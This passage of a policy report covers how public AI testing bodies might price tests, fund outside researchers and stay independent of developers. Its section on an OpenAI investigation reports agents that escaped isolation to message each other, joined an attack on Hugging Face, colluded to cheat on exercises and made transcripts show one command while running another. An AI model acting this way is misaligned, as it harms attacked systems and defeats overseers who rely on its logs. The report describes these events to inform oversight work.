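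Hurel and colleagues suggest screening evaluators' staff, training them in security and assessing their organisation before giving access. This is harder for two academics running one test than for a large evaluator, which can spread the work over many projects. The testing body could pay for the checks, or have its own cleared staff run the researchers' questions and return only the scores. The second option would also help a foreign student who could not get clearance, though she could not follow up a surprising answer.

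Researchers need to know before they start whether they can publish. Kalkar and colleagues report disputes over publication even among the evaluators placed inside companies. A testing body could give the developer 30 days to fix a flaw and ask for dangerous details to be removed, then let the researcher publish. The developer should not be able to veto the conclusions, or to delay publication beyond the 30 days by not replying.

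### How research facilities set their terms

Public laboratories and computing programmes already decide whom to admit and what to charge. The DOE Office of Science's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the terms for the US Energy Department's user facilities, where outside scientists can use expensive equipment. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives American researchers computing time and commercial tokens. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* covers the Gateway route into Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR), and LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories* covers the European Union's supercomputers.

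| Programme | Price | Who qualifies | Who chooses | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Energy Department facilities | Free if the user will publish, full cost if not | Anyone, of any nationality | Expert reviewers | Yes, for free use |
| NAIRR pilot | Free | Researchers and teachers at eligible organisations based in the US | Expert reviewers, then a committee that includes the suppliers | Yes |
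| AIRR Gateway | Free, but firms must fund part of the project | UK researchers from universities, companies and other organisations | Programme staff, with a partial lottery | None stated in the call |
| EuroHPC for industry | Free for small AI firms, pay-per-use for others | Firms in eligible countries | First come, first served, with evaluation of the largest requests | Must credit EuroHPC in related publications and file a report |

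The Energy Department's rule bases the price on who benefits. A company that keeps its result secret pays full cost because it gets most of the benefit, whereas everyone can use a published result. A testing body could adopt the publishing condition without the full-cost price, since that price could drive out small developers.

The requirement to publish would also need an exception for dangerous results. A researcher who finds that a model can improve a nerve agent could give the details to the testing body and publish only a summary. The department's facilities also do not compete with private ones, and a testing body could follow the same rule by refusing to subsidise routine tests that private evaluators already sell.

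NAIRR is the closest match to AI testing. Its suppliers include Anthropic and OpenAI, and its list of suitable projects includes measuring the capabilities and security of existing models. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) says NAIRR has supported more than 800 research projects since 2024. NSF is setting up a permanent centre to run it. Applicants write up to three pages, at least two experts review each proposal, and a decision can take three months.

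NAIRR's weakness for red-teaming is that every supplier has a representative on the committee that matches projects with resources. Applicants can ask to stay hidden from the companies only if they request government resources alone. A researcher who needs OpenAI's tokens to look for flaws in OpenAI's models may therefore have to show the company her plan. A testing body could avoid this by buying the tokens itself, or by accepting a yearly block of credits and deciding alone who uses them.

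AIRR requires firms to put their own money into a project, to show that they value the help. In an early-stage project, free computing can make up at most 70% of eligible costs for a small firm, 60% for a medium-sized firm and 50% for a large one. A small firm that receives computing worth $70,000 must therefore spend at least $30,000 of its own money on the project, while a large firm that receives the same amount must spend at least $70,000. For work closer to a finished product, the limits fall to 45%, 35% and 25%. Universities do not have to contribute.

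EuroHPC puts more weight on speed. Small firms and new users can start within two working days (EuroHPC JU, *Playground Access to AI factories*, 2025). Requests for up to 50,000 hours on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, get an answer within four working days (EuroHPC JU, *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*). Only larger requests go through a full evaluation. Industrial AI projects can use up to 30% of access time (ADR Association, 2025), which stops them from crowding out other users.

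GPU hours from AIRR or EuroHPC would not solve the chemist's problem. She could use them to run an open-weight model, but not a model that stays on its developer's machines.

The companies' programmes do offer access to closed models, but the companies choose who gets it. Anthropic gives free credits for safety topics it considers high priority, according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026). It also runs a science programme worth up to $20,000 in credits, according to UBC's *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025), although The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program* gives that figure as a monthly limit. Applicants need to pass a biosecurity review, and Anthropic keeps "sole discretion" over who is eligible.

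OpenAI offers its credits to researchers at universities, other research organisations and non-profits. It also runs a safety fellowship that pays a stipend and expects each fellow to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset. Fellows get no access to its internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) reports that a much larger programme will give 100,000 academics free use of ChatGPT's advanced features. That programme is meant to help scientists work with AI rather than test it.

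These programmes are useful, and a testing body should not pay for work they already cover. But a researcher who hopes to renew her credits has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company that gave them. Longpre and colleagues also report researchers' strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get in. Public money is most useful for projects that no developer would support.

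### Three access tiers

A testing body could combine these rules into three tiers, with more checks as the work becomes more dangerous.

| Tier | What the user gets | Price | Proof required | Misuse to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open tools | Testing software, sample questions and recorded answers | Free | None | Learning secret test questions or dangerous methods |
| Subsidised credits | Tokens for public models and written permission to test them | Free up to $5,000, then the cost of the tokens | Identity, evidence of relevant skill and a short plan with a cost estimate | Spending tokens on ordinary business, copying a model or spreading ways around its safeguards |
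| Supervised access | Models without safeguards, in a secure setting | Free for research in the public interest, marginal cost for private work | Background check, expertise in the hazard and an approved plan for handling results | Stealing a model or taking dangerous answers away |

The testing body cannot take back an open tool after publishing it, so it needs to leave dangerous material out. A chemistry suite could have a public version, with harmless questions that show how the marking works, and a secret version that the body uses for its own tests. Recorded answers also need to be checked for dangerous material before release.

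The hardest part of offering subsidised credits is checking applicants' identities without shutting out people who work alone. NAIRR and AIRR both refuse applications from Gmail addresses. This is an easy way to stop fake applicants, but it also excludes an independent security researcher with a good record. The testing body could accept published work or two references instead of a university address.

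Each award should have its own account with a spending limit and an end date. Staff should look for usage that does not fit the award's plan, such as a medical study that sends millions of unrelated questions. That could be an attempt at distillation, or training a new model on another model's answers. The agreement should ban training on the answers but let researchers store them, because others need them to check the work.

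In supervised access, the body controls the room, the computer and the results. Hurel and colleagues suggest session logs, passwords that expire automatically and systems that block copying. They also suggest requiring evaluators to tell the developer about a dangerous capability within a fixed number of hours. A researcher could take away scores and a written summary, but not the answers. This tier will be slow and expensive, so the body should first check whether a harmless substitute could answer the question.

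Small developers bring their own models, so they rarely need permission or free tokens. They can use the open tools to find simple faults, then pay for a light test before deciding on a full one. The example body spends $110,000 on 24 staff weeks, so a light test that takes four staff weeks would cost about $18,000. Adding $10,000 of tokens would bring the price to about $28,000. A developer with $3 million in yearly revenue could afford $28,000 much more easily than $250,000.

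A start-up that builds its product on another company's model can test its own instructions and filters, but it needs the other company's permission to switch off the underlying safeguards.

### A budget for 200 projects

If the example body gives 200 projects $5,000 of tokens each, it spends $1 million, or 2% of its $50 million budget. Review and supervision add a little more. The figures below are based on 400 groups applying and the body's staff cost of about $115 an hour.

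| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 200 projects × $5,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Review | 400 applications × 2 reviewers × 1 hour × $115 | $92,000 |
| Supervised access | 10 of the projects × 80 staff hours × $115 | $92,000 |
| Total | | $1,184,000 |

The total is about 2.4% of the budget. If large developers paid for it through the levy, the rate would rise from 0.02% of their revenue to about 0.0206%. The estimate leaves out secure rooms, which would add to the cost if the existing ones were full.

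The $5,000 award would pay for about 500 of the AI Security Institute's cyber runs at their average price, six rounds of the agent benchmarks that cost a median of $800, or a quarter of Epoch AI's benchmark run. It is therefore enough to study a narrow question about one or two models, but not to compare the five leading models in depth.

The body could fund more awards by paying in stages. NAIRR offers small start-up awards, decided within two weeks, so that researchers can measure their costs before asking for more. If the example body gave each of the 200 groups $500 for a trial run, and only 150 showed that their test works and received the other $4,500, the tokens would cost $775,000. The $225,000 saved would pay for 45 more awards of $5,000. AIRR also lets users who have used over 90% of their allowance ask once for another 50%.

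The same $1,184,000 would pay the marginal cost of nearly five more full tests. If each had a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw, as in the earlier ranking example, together they would find about half a flaw on average. The research projects would match that if roughly one in 400 found a serious flaw. That rate seems easy to reach, but the comparison favours the projects because it counts every serious flaw equally. A full test can happen before a model's release, when a fix prevents more harm, while most of the projects would test models already available to the public. However, the researchers may look for dangers that the body's own test suites leave out.

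### Choosing between applicants

A long review makes little sense for a $5,000 award. If two reviewers each spent ten hours on every application, reviewing 400 would cost $920,000, almost as much as the tokens. A longer form would also take applicants more time, including the half who get nothing. Expert review is still the best way to catch a badly designed test, and supervised access needs it because a mistake there could be dangerous.

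First come, first served works well for the $500 trial awards. A few researchers might waste the money, but the losses would be small and everyone would get a quick answer. For larger awards, the same rule would favour groups with spare staff, as it does with test slots.

A lottery among sound proposals avoids that problem and spares reviewers from ranking proposals of nearly equal merit. On AIRR's Gateway route, staff sort applications into three tiers. The top tier gets computing time first, and the programme can draw names at random if there is not enough for every application in it. New users have priority within that tier. Applications in the middle tier may also enter a draw. Suppose the example body's reviewers rate 60 of the 400 applications as excellent and reject 100. The other 240 then enter a draw for the remaining 140 awards, so each has a 58% chance.

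People can improve their chances in a lottery by entering many times. AIRR sets no limit on the number of applications from one researcher, but each has to stand alone. At the example body, a laboratory that entered five similar proposals in the draw could expect about three awards. Limiting each group to one entry per round would prevent this.

### Discounts for small firms

Any discount for small firms gives large ones a reason to look small. Suppose the example body charges developers with less than $5 million in revenue $150,000 for a full test and everyone else $250,000. A large developer could put a model into a subsidiary with $2 million in sales and save $100,000. If the body instead recovered its fixed costs through test prices, charging large developers $1.85 million and small ones $250,000, the same move would save $1.6 million. Recovering fixed costs through a levy on revenue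 reduces this incentive because the two test prices can stay close together.

The usual solution is to count the revenue of the whole corporate group. Part-ownership also needs a rule. Under the European Commission's 2003 definition of small firms, which UKRI applies to some awards, an applicant's revenue generally includes all the revenue of a company that controls it, and a proportional share of the revenue of a company that owns between 25% and 50% of it. A start-up with $3 million in revenue would therefore not qualify as small if a developer with $100 billion in revenue owned 30% of it, because the start-up would be treated as having about $30 billion.

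A limit on AI spending, like the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, would exclude well-funded start-ups with little revenue from the discount. The body should also check who built the model. Otherwise, a large developer could ask a small reseller to submit the large developer's model, then read the report. The discounted test should cover only what the small firm has added, and the large developer should pay the normal price for a report on the underlying model.

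Applicants should name their owners and the supplier of any model they build on, and the body should check these claims before giving the discount. Asking cheats to repay the discount later would not deter them. If the body catches one false claim in ten, a firm that saves $100,000 expects to repay only $10,000. The penalty would have to exceed $1 million to make cheating unprofitable on average, and a body that runs voluntary tests may have no power to impose penalties. The body could more easily refuse discounts to the whole corporate group for several years.

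## Keeping the tester independent of those who pay

Tests need money, tokens and access to models, and whoever supplies these may gain some influence over the findings, even without offering a bribe or making a request. A tester may soften a report because it fears losing a client. It may earn more, or keep its funding, by giving a favourable or quick answer. It may also rely on credits or access that the developer can withdraw.

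### Fear of losing a client

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they were selling. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency would go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed. The agencies might have made some of the same mistakes if investors had paid them, so the episode is weak evidence about the effect of payment alone.

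A field experiment in Gujarat, India, gives better evidence because it compared two ways of paying auditors. Industrial plants there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. According to 3ie, which funds and publishes studies of development programmes, the trial covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat and moved 233 of them to a new system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these 233 plants and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, enough to cover the cost of the measurements and leave a modest profit. Independent agencies repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

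*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors under the old system routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. These auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much plants usually differ.

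The trial introduced central payment, repeat measurements and a bonus together, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. Checking an AI test is also harder than checking a chimney, because a second tester may get a higher score from the same model by finding better prompts, even if the first tester was honest.

Even when the law requires a test, a tester chosen by the company is still under pressure to be lenient. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A strict auditor could lose business under that law unless the rules stop developers from choosing a more lenient one. California's SB 813, as passed in 2026, creates a state designation for verifiers but does not require developers to use them, so a strict verifier could lose all its customers.

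The financial pressure on a public testing body to please developers depends on what it charges per test. At $1.85 million a test, the example body would be $8 million a year short if one large developer left, so it would risk that much whenever it wrote an unwelcome report about one. If a levy covered its fixed cost and it charged only the marginal cost of $250,000 a test, losing a developer would reduce its costs as much as its fees, and the developer would still owe the levy. Charging marginal cost therefore protects the tester's independence as well as keeping small developers in. The body might still go easy on a large developer to keep it in a voluntary scheme, since it would have less to show the legislature if that developer left.

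### Fees that depend on the answer

The US Patent and Trademark Office charges applicants less than half the cost of examining their applications. It makes up the difference with fees that owners pay when it grants a patent and when they renew it. These fees provide more than half of its budget, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. The office therefore earns more by granting a patent than by refusing one.

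*Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2013) tested whether relying on fees affects the patent office's decisions. According to a 2012 post on the legal blog Written Description, *Michael Frakes & Melissa Wasserman*, they used more than two decades of grant rates. They compared the years before and after 1991, when the office came to depend almost entirely on fees. If fees influenced its decisions, grant rates should have risen most for the patents that would bring in the most money. They found that the office favoured technologies whose owners usually renew their patents, and large applicants, which pay higher fees than small ones.

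Comparing the two periods rules out differences that were always there, such as large companies having better lawyers. Some changes in law or technology from around the same time could still explain the result, so the study is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial.

In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Wasserman proposed ending the fee for issuing a patent. She would keep renewal fees, because they lead owners to give up patents they no longer value, but the patent office's funding would no longer depend on those fees.

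An AI testing body could create the same problem by underpricing tests and charging for approval. Suppose the example body charged $100,000 for a test that costs $250,000, then collected $400,000 from each developer whose model passed. With 40 tests, it would need 15 passes to cover its marginal costs. If only 12 models deserved to pass, it would be $1.2 million short, and it could cover that shortfall by passing three models that should have failed.

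A yearly charge for each model on sale, like the one for drugs, could have a similar effect if the body could block releases. The body can avoid this by fixing the total it collects and dividing it among the models on sale. Fewer approvals would then raise the charge for each model without changing the body's income.

Developers who pay for testing may also expect it to be fast. When US drug companies began paying fees, the FDA took on deadlines for its reviews. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline. Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 27.8.

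FDA staff disputed the accuracy of the data and the conclusion. In 2012, Carpenter and other co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. But slow reviews harm patients too. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster approval under the fee system had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. Both groups could be right, since a deadline can do more good than harm and still lead to some careless decisions. None of this research separates the effect of the money from that of the deadlines.

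AI testers in the voluntary US scheme already have a deadline, the end of the 30-day access period. A tester that runs out of time should be able to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to be able to record insufficient evidence as a finding, so that a developer cannot get a pass by withholding information. The same rule would stop a developer from getting a pass by submitting its model late.

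### The investigation at OpenAI

A tester that refuses a developer's money can still depend on the developer. In July 2026, while OpenAI was running its agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outside investigators study what the agents had done, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

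Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that METR took no fee, in line with its standing policy, but accepted free credits for OpenAI's models. The investigators used about $400,000 of these credits, or roughly $300 for each of the 1,300 agent transcripts they reviewed. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total between 29 July and 16 August.

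The agreement covered seven questions. Six were about the models involved, the instructions they received, what they did, their reasoning, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the exercises had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, or the company's investigation and planned fixes. They also could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or how the behaviour arose in training.

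OpenAI also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. The company has since said publicly that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training as early as May and kept compromising its systems after 13 July. The investigators could not query the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed the investigators to quote the agents' raw reasoning in only 30 places, while their private report to the company quoted it in over 100. It also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They say on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

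Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They write that such concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their main claims. Readers cannot tell which passages these concerns affected, and METR's refusal to take a fee did not prevent the problem.

Critics of the arrangement thought the team was too small and the questions too narrow, and some objected to calling the report independent. The choice of analysis tool was another reason for concern. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, mainly OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the activity, according to a shorter summary by Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and colleagues warn that their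 analysis agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Free credits encourage this dependence by making the company's own models the cheapest tool for investigating the company.

There is also a good case for the arrangement. The investigators had no legal right to enter OpenAI, so without its consent they would have seen nothing. When they wrote in their drafts that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied more. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third they had another 1,196, some of them repeats. OpenAI also raised the limit on their use of its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and switched off filters that had blocked their work. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

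The findings were unflattering. Besides the attack itself, the report describes agents that worked together for days to cheat on their exercises and learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. Greenblatt calls the investigation an "excellent precedent" for independent inquiries. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* credits the investigation with informing the company's own analysis.

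METR's other work also suggests that testers can report unwelcome conclusions while relying on companies' goodwill for access. For a risk report covered in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge. However, these examples cannot show how much a tester leaves out.

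With another $400,000, METR could have paid for the tokens instead of relying on credits, but it would still have needed OpenAI's permission to see the transcripts, use the models without filters and interview staff. A public testing body is in the same position when it tests an unreleased model under a voluntary agreement. Only a legal right of access, such as the one the European Commission has under Article 92 of the AI Act, removes the developer's power to refuse.

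### Credits without a bill

Free credits can also weaken a tester's control over its own spending. In March 2026, a METR researcher put an AI-written app on a personal cloud server, and a fault disabled its login check. An attacker obtained a key to METR's account with a model developer and used it for three weeks. METR (2026) values the stolen credits at about $600,000, 50% more than the OpenAI investigation used. Because the developer had given METR the credits for free, Infosecurity Magazine describes the figure as commercial value rather than a direct loss in *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*.

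METR gives several reasons for missing the theft. Its staff were used to large volumes of tokens and to error messages about usage limits, and its dashboard did not show all users when requests were hitting those limits. METR was not paying, so it had no natural ceiling on spending, and it could not set a limit on that kind of key. It has since added spending alerts where it can.

A paying customer would probably have noticed a $600,000 bill sooner. A testing body that accepts credits should therefore track them like cash, with a budget for each test and an alert when usage exceeds it. It should also publish the value of the credits each year, since readers who see "no fee" may assume the developer contributed nothing.

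The example body could keep a reserve in case a developer withdrew its credits. A large developer's five tests use $500,000 of tokens a year, so a reserve of that size, 1% of the body's budget, would let it finish the year's tests of one such developer at list prices. Without a reserve, it might have to either cut the tests short or keep the developer happy.

Before publishing its account of the theft, METR also showed it to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes after their feedback. This kind of review can catch errors and protect secrets, but it becomes a risk when a tester needs the companies' approval. The tester should therefore decide in advance which comments it has to accept.

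### Pooled funds and assigned testers

Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring developers to pay into a pooled fund. A separate administrator would choose an IVO, a licensed private evaluator, for each job and pay it from the fund. They draw on several existing arrangements, none of which solves the whole problem.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who is in charge | Weak point as a model for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
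| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects US auditors | Public companies and broker-dealers, by law | A non-profit overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission | Companies still choose and pay their own auditors |
| "Skilled person" reviews of British financial firms | The firm under review | The regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer | The firm may pick its own reviewer |
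| International Accord on safety in garment factories | Clothing brands, on a sliding scale | A shared secretariat | Brands can decline to sign |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and vehicle makers | Separate research and review committees | Some of the money depends on a government budget |

Under the proposal, evaluators would bid for a test by submitting a plan. A committee would first reject plans that fell short on method, security or staffing, then compare the prices of the rest. If several evaluators qualified, they could take turns or compete. The developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not ask for one it liked better.

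Assigning testers at random would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient one, but it would take time and need enough testers to choose from. Kalkar and colleagues say that there are few qualified evaluators, and that many come from the leading companies or share social circles with their staff. If four organisations could test a model for biological risks and two had conflicts, a random draw would add little. A public testing body could start by assigning its own staff to developers at random and moving them every year or two, though it would lose some of the knowledge that evaluators build up about one company's systems.

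Fixing the fee in advance stops a developer from paying more for a more favorable report, but it can reward poor work. Suppose a private tester receives $250,000 for a job that costs $230,000 to do properly and $150,000 to do badly. The tester makes $80,000 more by doing it badly. If the fund rechecks a quarter of all tests, and a recheck always exposes bad work, the penalty must exceed $320,000 to make bad work less profitable than proper work.

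Having someone else repeat four of the example body's 40 tests in full would cost about $1 million a year. If large developers paid for this through the levy, the rate would rise from 0.02% to 0.0205% of their revenue. The repeat tests would also use scarce staff and slots, so the body could instead have only the parts most open to judgement repeated, or have a second team read the original transcripts.

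Payment should not depend on the result. Kalkar and colleagues would pay evaluators at agreed stages, such as when they finish collecting data and when they submit the final assessment. Evaluators would have to follow their approved plan or justify any changes, but would earn the same whether or not they found failures. A bonus for each flaw would encourage them to report trivial ones. Gujarat's bonus rewarded accuracy instead, which was possible because someone could measure the smoke again.

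Kalkar and colleagues would also bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess. A tester that earns $1 million a year from helping a developer fix its model has a reason to be gentle in a $250,000 test. Retesting a fix doesn't create the same conflict, because the tester is still only measuring. Kalkar and colleagues would bar the body that designates evaluators from carrying out evaluations itself. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have had CAISI do both.

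Pooled money does not give the tester a right to publish, so the testing agreement must grant one. A reasonable clause would let the developer remove trade secrets and dangerous details but not conclusions, and would require the report to mark each cut and give the reason. The OpenAI investigation is a partial model because Wijk and colleagues disclosed the terms and agreed with the company on how to describe what it had removed. A stronger clause would send disputes to an outside panel. Kalkar and colleagues suggest this for disputes over findings, and would keep unresolved ones visible in the record.

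Developers will probably share less if the testing body has strong rights to publish its findings. A company in a voluntary scheme may refuse to show an internal model if it cannot control what the public learns about the model. The testing body could keep its reports on unreleased models private and publish them after release. If the developer never releases the model, the body could publish a summary after a fixed period.

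### Pressure from the government

A testing body that takes no money from developers still depends on the officials who set its budget and appoint its head. In June 2026, for example, the administration halted CAISI's publications. Transformer, which reported the halt, gives no reason for it, and there may have been security grounds. Two of Transformer's sources said CAISI kept testing models, so the government stopped it from publishing without having to cut its budget.

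Transformer also reports that in April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. An evaluator who saw this might hesitate to write a report that helped or harmed a company the White House had views on.

Control over funding gives Congress influence too. Some lawmakers wanted the AI Security and Innovation Act to authorise more than $20 million a year for CAISI. They were stopped by a House rule that bars bills from authorising more for an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. A committee that can hold down a budget can also do so to show displeasure, though this ceiling was not a punishment for anything CAISI had found. If taxpayers funded the example body's $40 million fixed cost, a 10% cut would remove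 $4 million, as much as the body spends on tokens in a year.

A levy would reduce this risk if the law let the body spend the income without a yearly vote. Splitting the fixed cost between a levy and taxes would also help. If the levy provided $30 million and taxes provided $10 million, a 10% cut in the tax money would cost the body only $1 million. Neither arrangement would have prevented the halt in publication, because a body inside a government department has to follow the department's orders wherever its money comes from.

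Publication needs its own legal protection. A law could require the body to publish a summary of each test of a released model within, say, 60 days, and to give the legislature a written reason for any delay. The law would need a security exception, but officials could misuse it, so a committee with the right clearances should see the full report. The body could also carry out some tests jointly with a foreign counterpart. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute already have a memorandum on sharing research and model testing, and one government would find it harder to suppress a result that another also held.

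The rule should cover domestic and foreign models equally. NIST still lists its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. If a government published its tests of foreign models but withheld those of its own companies' models, readers could wrongly assume that the tests of domestic models had found no problems.

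## Publishing the tariff and reviewing it

A published price list helps protect a testing body's independence, because it leaves the body and a developer little to negotiate. The developer should be able to work out the full bill from it in advance, including what it would owe if a test overruns or it cancels the release. NIST already publishes prices of this kind for checking encryption products.

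### NIST's fees for checking encryption products

NIST's Cryptographic Module Validation Program checks whether encryption software and hardware meet a federal security standard. A private laboratory tests the product, and NIST reviews the laboratory's report. According to NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016), the laboratory and NIST charge separately, so a company pays more than NIST's fee.

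NIST kept most of its fees for 2026 the same as in 2025:

| Submission | Fee | Extra fee for a complex or poor-quality report |
|---|---|---|
| New product, security level 1 | $16,000 | $3,000 |
| New product, security level 2 | $17,000 | $4,000 |
| New product, security level 3 | $17,500 | $4,000 |
| New product, security level 4 | $19,000 | $4,000 |
| Update to a product | $5,500 | $1,500 |
| Most smaller changes | $2,500 | $1,000 |
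| Some minor changes | None | $1,000 |

The extra fee gives companies a reason to send a clear and complete report. An AI testing body could likewise charge for time it loses when a developer sends the wrong version of a model or fails to set up access.

NIST does not validate a product until it has collected all the fees. An AI testing body has no certificate to hold back, and withholding a report of a dangerous flaw over an unpaid bill would be reckless. The body should therefore collect most of its fee before a test starts.

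NIST has also introduced charges gradually. When it began checking entropy sources, which supply the random numbers that encryption needs, it charged nothing but warned that this would probably change. The fee was $4,000 in 2023 and $5,500 by 2025. In an older notice, NIST applied the basic review fee only to companies that had hired a laboratory after 18 July 2002.

NIST's schedule does not cover waivers, refunds or appeals. An AI testing body needs rules for all three, because developers often change their release plans and some cannot afford a full test.

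### A schedule for the example body

The schedule below is one defensible choice. Its levy raises $31.2 million, which covers $30 million of the example body's fixed cost and about $1.2 million for researchers. Taxes pay the other $10 million of the fixed cost, which funds tests that no developer orders. In the United States, the levy would need a new law.

| Item | Amount or rule | Who pays, and when | Assumption |
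|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly levy | 0.0156% of worldwide revenue | Developers with over $500 million in revenue, 30 days after the invoice | Their combined revenue is $200 billion |
| Full test, with red-teaming and a written report | $250,000, of which $100,000 is for tokens | The developer pays $50,000 on booking and the rest before the test | The price equals marginal cost, and there are enough slots |
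| Light test, mostly automated, with a short report | $28,000 | The developer, before the test | It takes four staff weeks and $10,000 of tokens |
| Retest of a fix | $28,000 | The developer, before the retest | It takes as much work as a light test |
| Extra work the developer causes | $115 an hour | The developer, 30 days after the invoice | The rate covers staff time but no fixed costs |
| Researcher credits | Free up to $5,000 per project, then the cost of the tokens | The levy pays for the free part, and researchers pay for any extra in advance | The body supports 200 projects a year |
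| Cancelled release | Full refund up to 30 days before the test, then a refund minus costs | The body, within 30 days | Another developer can use the slot at a month's notice |
| Waiver of a test fee | Free if the expected public benefit exceeds the cost | Taxes | The developer would not pay for the test itself |
| Appeal against a bill or a refused waiver | Free, within 30 days of the decision | The developer still pays any part of the bill it accepts | Time and token records can settle most disputes |
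| Tokens from the developer | Discount at list price, up to $100,000 | The body deducts it from the final payment | The list price equals the supply cost |

Suppose a developer cancels a release after the testers have worked 10 of the planned 24 staff weeks and used $40,000 of tokens. The staff time costs $46,000, so the body keeps $86,000 and refunds $164,000. Once the testers have shared a serious finding, the developer should owe the full price. Otherwise, it could save money by stopping a test that was going badly.

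The retest fee could discourage developers from having their fixes checked. If it does, including retests in the original price may be worthwhile. This would add $14,000 to the price of each full test if half of the 40 full tests led to a retest.

The discount for tokens needs a limit because the developer sets its own list price and could put a high price on a new model to claim a larger discount. If an unreleased model has no list price, the body can use the price of the developer's most similar model and correct the bill later. Free tokens should not reduce the levy because they do not pay for test suites or secure rooms.

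The appeals rule matters because a faulty log can double a bill, as Liu found with AI agent benchmarks. An official outside the testing team should hear the appeal, which should cover only the bill so that a developer cannot use it to delay or change the findings.

Someone also has to pay for each waiver. *Federal User Fees* (2008), a guide by the US Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how commercial ships paid for agricultural inspections of private boats that owed no fee. GAO suggests covering the cost with taxes instead when an exemption serves a public purpose.

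### If token costs double

Suppose the token cost of a full test doubles from $100,000 to $200,000. The marginal cost then rises from $250,000 to $350,000, and 40 tests cost $4 million more. The body could fix its price for the year, index it to token costs so that it changes with them, or index it but cap the increase at $50,000.

| | Fixed price | Indexed price | Indexed price with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
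| Price per test | $250,000 | $350,000 | $300,000 |
| Extra fees from large developers | None | $2.5 million | $1.25 million |
| Extra fees from small developers | None | $1.5 million | $0.75 million |
| Shortfall for the body | $4 million | None | $2 million |

These figures assume that developers still order all 40 tests. With a fixed price, the body could take the $4 million from its reserve and recover it through the next year's levy. Large developers would pay all of it, and their rate would rise from 0.0156% to 0.0176% for a year. If the law did not allow this, taxpayers would have to pay or the body would have to run fewer tests.

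With an indexed price, a small developer that values its test at $300,000 would drop out. That is the right result unless the test would benefit the public by more than $50,000.

Indexing the tariff to the average token cost could be unfair, because the newest models may account for the whole increase. If the extra $4 million came only from the large developers' 25 tests, each of those tests would cost $160,000 more to run, but small developers would still pay $1.5 million for the increase under indexing.

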